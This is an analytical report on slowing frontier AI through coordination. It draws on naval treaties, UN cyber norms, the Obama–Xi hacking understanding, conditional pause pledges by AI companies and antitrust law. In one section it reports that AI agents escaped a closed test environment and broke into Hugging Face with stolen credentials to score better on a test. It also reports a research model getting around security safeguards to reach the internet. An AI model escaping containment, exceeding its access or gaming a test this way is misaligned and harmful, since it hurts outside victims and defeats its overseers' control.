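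The same draft covers clusters of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so developers might build many clusters just below that size. When the London treaty exempted warships of up to 600 tons, four navies designed torpedo boats or small escorts to exploit the exemption. Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they could make a cluster of the same size several times more capable in a year. Naval engineers also learned to get more out of each ton, but they did not improve a 35,000-ton ship that quickly.

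Scrapping a battleship was also harder to reverse than deleting a model is. A navy needed years and a great deal of steel to replace the ship, but a developer may have kept a copy of the model's weights, and its researchers still know how to train another.

A pause in AI development would also fix a ranking, with China behind the United States for as long as the pause lasted. Chinese leaders could come to resent that, as Japanese officers resented the 5:3 ratio, even if the pause restrained the Americans more. In 1922 Japan got a freeze on Pacific bases in return, which was enough for its government at the time.

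The naval rivalry differs from AI development most in what the rivals feared. A battleship could not destroy the country that built it, so the common interest in restraint was mostly in saving money, and it lasted only while governments wanted to save. A shared fear that AI could escape control would be a stronger reason to hold back, but that fear would have to survive changes of government in both countries.

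## Agreed limits on state hacking

Governments' agreements to limit hacking restrict some uses of hacking tools but not the tools themselves. The tools are software, which is easy to copy and hide, so governments can't count them the way the naval powers of the 1920s could count each other's battleships.

### What states have agreed

In June 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) calls them voluntary and non-binding. Three of them restrict what a state may do. A state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or impair its service to the public. It should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams or use its own teams for attacks. It also should not knowingly let anyone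 use its territory for internationally wrongful acts.

Under the other eight norms, states should cooperate on stability, weigh all the evidence about an incident, help each other prosecute criminals, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and encourage the reporting of software flaws.

The infrastructure norm applies only to activity that already violates a state's obligations under international law, and governments have not settled what those obligations are online. Only 37 states have published a position on the question, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

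On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a separate understanding about commercial theft. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The understanding did not cover spying for military or diplomatic purposes. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline. Neither gained inspection rights, and the text set no penalty for violations.

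Obama said at the time that the United States did not engage in commercial espionage anyway (White House transcript, 2015). By that account, it gave up no hacking and could only offer China a chance to avoid sanctions. The understanding was therefore closer to a bargain under threat than to mutual restraint. Segal reports in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and that the G20 countries accepted the same norm in November.

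All UN members later reaffirmed the eleven norms, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*. That guide lists espionage among the activities the norms discourage, but the 2015 text never mentions espionage. Its closest provision is a request to respect privacy.

A working group open to every UN member began in 2021 and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean calls this a significant breakthrough but thinks the report does too little to put the norms into practice. Digital Watch reported that many countries were disappointed when delegates removed a voluntary checklist for doing so.

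A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group and held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two groups that will work on new threats to infrastructure and on helping countries protect themselves. Delegates argued about who should choose the groups' leaders and which outside organisations could attend. The new body is a forum for discussion and has no power to investigate an attack or punish the state responsible.

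### Why Chinese intrusions fell

The security company FireEye found that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The Obama–Xi understanding seemed to be working within a year, but FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the study behind that figure, dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. FireEye had identified 262 successful intrusions by 72 groups since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks.

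The table below combines FireEye's dates with counts from Segal and from The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. The counts may not be exactly comparable.

| Date | Event | Active intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | A public report links a Chinese army unit to years of corporate theft | About 60 |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese army officers | |
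| Early 2015 | | Just over 30 |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for serious hacking | |
| September 2015 | News reports describe planned sanctions, and the presidents then announce the understanding | About 24 |
| December 2015 | China moves its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force | |
| May 2016 | | Fewer than 10 |

On these figures, around two-thirds of the fall came before the understanding, so the understanding cannot explain most of it. The Cipher Brief argues that China agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted. If so, the understanding was close to a harmony game.

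American pressure fits the timing better. The indictments came just before the decline began, and the threat of sanctions came while intrusions were still falling. But Xi was also cracking down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own purposes, which could have stopped some hacking Beijing had never ordered. The military reorganisation of December 2015 came too late to start the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

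Chinese hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye can count only the intrusions it finds, and a critic in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called its sample small. But better concealment could explain the whole decline only if FireEye's chance of finding an intrusion had also fallen by 90 percent. If that chance had halved, the true number of intrusions would still have fallen by 80 percent. Some hackers probably switched to other targets. Segal cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

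The most likely explanation is that American pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the theft, and that the understanding let China avoid sanctions by promising a reduction that had already begun. The promise may still have helped, since intrusions kept falling after September 2015.

The restraint did not last. Experts told Geller that hacking had returned to its earlier pace as trade tensions rose after Donald Trump's election. In November 2018, according to the South China Morning Post, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the understanding, but also that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. A month later, the US government accused hackers associated with China's Ministry of State Security of breaking into companies that run other firms' computer networks and using that access to reach clients in at least 12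 countries. Even then, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018) said in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* only that they were concerned this violated China's commitments.

The understanding's wording made a firmer accusation difficult. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) finds few intrusions after 2015 that clearly broke its terms. A government that steals navigation technology can say the theft was for defence, and the United States had itself hacked foreign companies, including Huawei and Petrobras. One of the clearer violations involved Boyusec, a nominally private Chinese company that seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security. Its victims included the American firm Trimble, and US prosecutors stressed that the satellite-positioning technology stolen from Trimble had no military use.

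### Attacks on infrastructure

The UN norm on critical infrastructure was less than six months old when hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015. Nearly 230,000 people lost power, according to CyberScoop. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. The United States did not charge anyone until October 2020, when it charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over this and later attacks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Prosecutors worked with Ukraine, Britain and other governments, and with companies including Google and Cisco.

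The same indictment covers NotPetya, malware that Russia released against Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to about 200,000 computers worldwide and made their data unusable. The Danish shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million to recover, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, but their statements included no evidence. American conduct had also contributed to the damage, because NotPetya exploited a flaw in Microsoft software that had become public through a leak of NSA tools. Under the norms, states should prevent such tools from spreading.

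Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two groups of Chinese hackers. Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States and four allies exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies said that it had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and kept access to some for at least five years. They concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. They based this on the hackers' methods and on the targets, many of which had little value for ordinary spying. China denied responsibility.

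In November 2024 American agencies announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. They had stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published technical evidence and linked the campaign to three Chinese companies that supply the country's army and intelligence services.

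It isn't clear that either campaign broke a UN norm. Salt Typhoon was espionage, which the norms don't mention. Volt Typhoon had access to critical infrastructure, but the norm forbids only damaging it or impairing its service. A state can therefore spend years preparing to attack a power grid without violating the norm until the attack causes harm.

### Why violations are hard to deter

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is slow because one piece of evidence rarely settles it. The security firm FireEye compares the hackers' tools, working hours, language settings, servers and choice of victims. Hackers can fake some of these clues, though they often make mistakes that expose them. Even when the victim is convinced, it has to persuade others. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, point out that many states lack the skills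 to check an accusation or the confidence to act on it.

A penalty also deters less when it is delayed or uncertain. Suppose a government has a discount factor of 0.98 a month and sees a 50 percent chance that anyone will prove its involvement. A penalty that comes 58 months after the attack, as the charges over Ukraine's grid did, then deters it only as much as an immediate, certain penalty about 15 percent as large. To deter the attack, the delayed penalty would have to be more than six times the gain.

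The penalties for Russia were small by this standard. The indicted officers are unlikely to face trial unless they leave Russia. An American official declined to tell reporters what the promised "international consequences" for NotPetya would be, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The sanctions that followed in March 2018 fell partly on agencies already under sanctions. Prosecutors estimated that the GRU's malware cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion.

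A harsher response is hard to design. Borghard and Lonergan note that a victim may lack access to a suitable target for a counterattack, and that a physical response to purely virtual damage may seem disproportionate.

The number of possible culprits adds to the difficulty. FireEye's 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye often could not tell how much the state directed them. In the 2018 case about network-management companies, the US Department of Justice charged two men who worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local state security bureau. A government that hires such a company can deny knowing about the hacking. Both the UN norm on territory and the Obama–Xi understanding apply only to what a state knowingly does or supports. At the July 2026 UN meeting, delegates complained about proxies and warned that AI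 was making hacking easier for groups with few resources.

Inspections would not solve this. Because people can write malware almost anywhere, inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and what they learned would help them attack those networks. This is an extreme case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Spying is a poor substitute because a state has to break into a rival's network to see inside it, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile base from orbit. The rival may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

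This ambiguity is permanent because states tacitly accept spying, as The Republic of Agora (2025) observes. An intruder who can copy files can often use the same access to destroy them, so a defender that finds an intruder may be looking at ordinary spying or at the first stage of a forbidden attack.

### What the norms may still achieve

Defenders of the norms argue that a shared standard makes it easier for governments to act together against a violator, even if it does not stop hacking altogether. The United States and its allies coordinated their accusations over NotPetya, and in July 2020 the European Union included the GRU unit responsible in its first sanctions for hacking. More governments joined the Salt Typhoon statement five years later, although espionage breaks no UN norm. Fear of the same hackers can also bring allies together, so it is hard to know how much the norms contributed.

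It is also unclear whether the norms have limited destructive attacks. No state has used hacking to cause mass deaths. The blackouts in Ukraine lasted hours, and Volt Typhoon is not known to have disrupted the infrastructure it entered. The norms may have encouraged this restraint, but so may fear of military retaliation. China may also have held back because Volt Typhoon's access would be most useful in a war.

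The fall in Chinese theft suggests that rivals can agree to limits even when relations are bad, since China accepted one during a tense period when the alternative was sanctions. The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests* recalls a contrary Cold War saying that countries don't want arms control when relations are bad and don't need it when relations are good. In game theory terms, that would leave only deadlock and harmony.

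The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that limits can also develop without negotiation. In their view, states are in constant contact in cyberspace and learn which operations their rivals will tolerate by seeing how they react. They call the result "agreed competition", in which states hack each other continually but stay below the level of armed conflict. In 2018, US Cyber Command adopted a related policy called persistent engagement, under which it operates continually against adversaries instead of waiting for an attack.

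Their argument explains why governments usually answer hacking with more hacking, indictments or sanctions, and almost never with force. The restraint it describes resembles the restraint over poison gas in the Second World War, which did not depend on trust. But tacit limits are easy to misread. NotPetya caused far more damage outside Ukraine than Russia had any obvious reason to want. Through constant contact, states may also have learned to tolerate intrusions into power and water systems, which would make a later war more dangerous.

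### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI models, like hacking tools, are software that companies and armies develop in secret and that can serve both civilian and military purposes. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to the cyber talks for lessons about military AI. The talks are most relevant to rules about how states use AI. If governments promised not to use AI agents against each other's power grids, a victim would still have to prove who had sent the agents, and the attacker could have used a model that anyone can download.

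Borghard and Lonergan name four obstacles to cyber arms control. Most of them are less severe for limits on training the most capable AI models, because that training depends on scarce chips and large sites.

| Obstacle | Hacking tools | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the rivals' strength | Nobody can count the tools | Observers can estimate chips and data centres, but capability is harder to judge |
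| Predicting the effect of new technology | New methods can appear without warning | Better algorithms can also appear without warning |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors would need access to all government networks | Inspectors could start with the largest known sites, but could miss hidden ones |
| Punishing a violation | The victim first has to prove who did it | A large site has an owner and stands on some state's territory, but punishing a powerful state is still hard |

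The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* recounts how the American plan for nuclear arms control in 1946 would have put uranium mining and processing under an international authority, because verification seemed impossible otherwise. The Soviet Union refused. The superpowers later made progress by limiting missile launchers, which each side could count from space. Cyber negotiators have not found anything similar to count, but AI negotiators could begin with large data centres, at least until better algorithms allow smaller ones to do the same work.

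Tacit limits are less likely to develop in AI than in hacking. Rival states hack each other thousands of times, and a victim usually recovers and can respond, so both sides can learn from their mistakes. The loser of a race to superintelligence might be unable to recover or respond.

An AI agreement could more easily avoid the loophole in the word "knowingly" by holding each government responsible for every large training run on its territory, whether or not it knew about the run. That standard would be unreasonable for hacking, which needs only a few people with computers, but a government can find out who is operating its country's largest data centres.

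Hacking would also affect an AI agreement directly. The Obama–Xi understanding would forbid China from stealing an American model's weights to help a Chinese company, but not from stealing them for its army. If the United States broke into a Chinese developer's network to check that it was observing an agreed pause, the developer would have good reason to think the intruders had come to steal its weights.

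## Conditional promises among AI companies

The leading AI companies have no agreement to slow down, but some have said what they would do if their rivals slowed down. A conditional promise takes the form "we will slow if the others verifiably do". It differs from a unilateral pause, in which a company stops regardless of what its rivals do, and from a binding contract, which a court can enforce. It also differs from a statement of intent, such as "AI development should be slower", which commits a company to no particular action and so can't be broken.

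### When a company would keep its word

In an assurance game with C at 2.5 and T at 2.0, a company whose rival has slowed gets 2.5 by keeping its promise and 2.0 by breaking it, so it would keep the promise even if nobody could punish it for breaking it. The rival only has to be about 44 percent confident that the company will keep its promise to slow down as well, and a public promise can provide that confidence. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, T is 3.2, so the same company gains 0.7 by breaking its promise. Its rival knows this and has no reason to believe the promise.

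A conditional promise would work in either game if it were carried out automatically. A rival facing a company that always copied its choice would get 2.5 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing, so it would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to make the company keep its promise. Fast retaliation, a legal penalty or public anger could do this. If breaking a promise reduced a company's payoff by more than 0.7 through lost staff, customers and reputation, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

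If each company promises to slow down after the others have, none has to start, and they can all keep racing indefinitely without breaking a promise. They could agree on a date to slow down together, or one could go first with a small step. A company that holds back while its rival advances does 0.4 worse than if it had raced too. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the step, a step one-tenth the size of fully holding back risks only 0.04 and still gives the rival something to match.

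With more companies, the chance that an arrangement starts depends on how many have to join. Suppose five companies are each 90 percent likely to honour a promise, independently of one another. If the arrangement needs all five, it has a 59 percent chance of starting. If four are enough, the chance is 92 percent, but the four may have to tolerate a fifth company that keeps racing.

### From the 2023 letter to Anthropic's offer

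In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and asked governments to impose one if developers did not act quickly. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

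Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reason to pause later, but it does not explain why the letter failed. The letter asked every company to stop without giving any of them reason to expect that the others would.

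Companies then published safety frameworks, which say what safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. Some of these promises depended on what competitors did, although they looked unilateral. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and still be more protective than the rival. Such exceptions make a framework easier to adopt because they limit how long a company has to hold back while a rival doesn't. They also mean that one careless developer can lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

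According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 to separate the steps it commits to taking from those it hopes all developers will take. The company would not commit to taking the second set alone.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, described conditions under which the company might change its mind and slow down. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and describes full recursive self-improvement as a possible future. If there were systems for verifying a slowdown, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported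 this as a call for an industry-wide pause. The offer was narrower, because it depended on verification systems that did not exist and its wording was closer to a forecast than a promise.

Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that each developer must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Anthropic's own offer left most of this open. The company also argued that a pause by one developer would achieve much less, because it would change who led without starting the missing wider deliberation.

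### A pause triggered by a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with fuller answers in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Developers, or auditors acting for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
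4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only after they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a conditional pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, or all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. In the fourth version, the law would require both the tests and the pause. Agreements between developers could conflict with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to.

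| | 2023 open letter | Anthropic's June 2026 offer | Alaga and Schuett's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the pause** | The letter itself | Other frontier developers slow down, and verification exists | Any developer's model fails the tests |
| **What lifts it** | At least six months pass | Not specified | Developers reach safety thresholds |
| **Who adjudicates** | Not specified | Not specified | The developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version |
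| **How others verify it** | Not specified | Systems that do not yet exist | Depends on the version, with a shared auditor as one option |

A failed test gives every developer the same signal to stop, so nobody has to persuade the others that it is time. But the developer that finds the danger has to stop first and tell its rivals, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. Its rivals also learn when they could gain most by continuing. The leader will probably be the first to fail a test, and a pause then would keep everyone else behind it, so the others may suspect that it chose the tests to suit itself. A shared auditor would help with both the weak testing and the suspicion, although the rivals would still need to check that work had stopped.

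### The Hugging Face incident and the September plan

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on a cybersecurity test, using a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

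Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident reached that level. A company that decides for itself whether the condition for a pause has been met can avoid pausing without openly breaking its promise.

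The incident also made it easier to believe that advancing alone is dangerous, because it did not depend on a hostile rival. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. If companies came to see advancing alone as that dangerous, T could fall below C.

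The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The employees addressed their request to the US government and did not ask any company to slow down yet. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because it helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in an assurance game, where a company may race only because it thinks its rivals are unaware of the danger. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

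On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

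Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, records the reactions that day. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

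These endorsements were statements of intent that didn't specify how much a company would slow or what its rivals would have to do first. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei had already written that if companies in democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

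Altman accepted part of Sacks's challenge. Besides promising to admit evaluators, he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### What the companies have done since September

| Company | What its leader endorsed | Slowdown since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed the plan | Delayed training its next model until at least January, and put limits on using and releasing new frontier models |
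| OpenAI | Altman agreed with the need for pacing | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October |
| Google | Hassabis supported the direction | None mentioned in coverage of the November announcements |
| SpaceXAI | Musk said Amodei was right | None mentioned in coverage of the November announcements |

OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, Axios reported. It stopped again in September after a research model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down to keep a promise to those rivals, because OpenAI stopped to deal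 with failures in its own systems and decided for itself when to restart.

The companies gave up little by pausing compared with what they would give up in the slowdown many people want. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. If the gap between two of them is three months, the September pause used up about an eighth of that gap.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. No security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). That makes it a better test of unilateral restraint than OpenAI's pauses. However, smaller-scale research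 continues, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and moved more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has therefore adopted roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait it recommends for everyone, which makes it possible to estimate how much of its restraint depends on others.

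The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Over the same six generations, the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures assume that nothing else advances during the waits, so the real delay would be shorter.

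METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the old speed.

Whether Anthropic would accept a full pause is also less clear than it was in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This does not formally withdraw the June offer, which covered both a slowdown and a pause, but a rival deciding whether to rely on the offer would have reason to ask which of the two Anthropic still meant.

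A more precise promise could state a share of compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A company could promise to observe the cap for as long as auditors confirmed that its rivals did too. This promise would specify what triggers the slowdown and how to verify it, but not what ends it. Anthropic plans to publish its own framework on the pace of development by 15 January, or explain why it has not.

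### Commercial pressure and the race to the top

A company that slows down risks losing customers and investors to its rivals. Anthropic published its June offer while preparing to go public, and raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public this year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The money at stake goes far beyond these two companies, with Axios reporting in July that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

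Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. Technology shares were recovering at the time, and the company had just joined some large stock indexes, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Their reaction to a six-week delay is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a year of lost sales.

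Staff push in the other direction. Skilled researchers can take their work to a competitor, and the September endorsements followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly about the danger of AI. Amodei relies on this pressure in his argument for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company that behaves responsibly and succeeds commercially. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

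This could reduce the reward for abandoning restraint, but the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company's success. The claim is also more plausible for some practices than for others. A rival can copy a testing method or admit evaluators without falling behind, but it would fall behind if it slowed development and the others did not.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this acceleration his main objection. He argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race too, and that the safety standard it sets is still woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all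 of its influence.

Häggström goes further and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position the blogger Scott Alexander opposed in an essay in November. A unilateral stop by Anthropic could persuade the other companies to follow if they are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would use the time to overtake Anthropic.

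## Domestic law as the enforcer among companies

A law can make a company hold back even if it doesn't trust its rivals to do the same. Suppose a government requires restraint, catches a fraction p of breaches and fines the company responsible an amount F. Advancing then carries an expected penalty of pF. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 0.7 by advancing if its rival holds back and 0.4 if its rival advances. Holding back is at least as good in both cases once

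pF ≥ 0.7.

The fine has to be at least 1.4 if the government catches half of all breaches, and 7 if it catches a tenth.

A smaller penalty can leave the companies in a game of chicken. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers T to 2.7 and R to 0.5, while C stays at 2.5 and S at 0.6. If one company then treats the fine as a business expense and advances, its rival does best by obeying the law. An assurance game needs less enforcement. With T at 2.0, an expected penalty of 0.4 is enough to make holding back at least as good as advancing, whatever the rival does.

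A company also can't pay a fine larger than what it has. A fine of 7 is more than twice the 3.2 that a company gets by advancing alone. If 3.2 is the most it can pay, the government has to catch at least 22 percent of breaches. And the government can't collect a fine after a catastrophe. In Gan's example, advancing alone has a 20 percent chance of causing one, so if the government catches half of breaches, the fine has to be 1.75 instead of 1.4. This is a reason to give the government power to stop dangerous training as well as to punish it.

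### Hockey helmets and cigarette advertisements

Thomas Schelling opened a 1973 essay on collective choices with ice hockey players, most of whom played without helmets even though they knew the danger. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player had told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the other players didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

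The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players. Most players already wore one by then, so the rule completed a change that was well under way. Veterans could sign a waiver to play without one, and the last player to do so retired only in 1997, which suggests that a few objected to wearing a helmet. The rule was easy to enforce because referees could see who was breaking it.

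American cigarette companies had a similar problem with television advertising. Each advertised partly to win smokers from the others, so a company that stopped alone risked losing customers. In 1969 the industry offered to stop advertising on television and radio together if Congress protected it from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertising from January 1971. Roy Gardner's textbook *Games for Business and Economics* reports that the companies spent $63 million less on advertising that year and made $91 million more in profit.

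The end of an advertising race probably explains only part of the extra profit. Since 1967, stations that ran cigarette advertisements had also had to broadcast anti-smoking messages, and these became much rarer after the ban. The ban also helped established brands by taking away a fast way for new ones to reach smokers. The savings on advertising didn't last. The companies moved money into magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 they were spending more than before the ban, at least before adjusting for inflation. The naval powers had similarly turned to cruisers when a treaty limited their battleships.

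### Why companies may be unable to bind themselves

AI companies that tried to write their own rule could be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

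The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead considers several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which developers pause after a model fails a safety test. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement carries much more risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. A pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for cheating if it is to last, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

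Companies might not be able to defend an agreement on safety grounds. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

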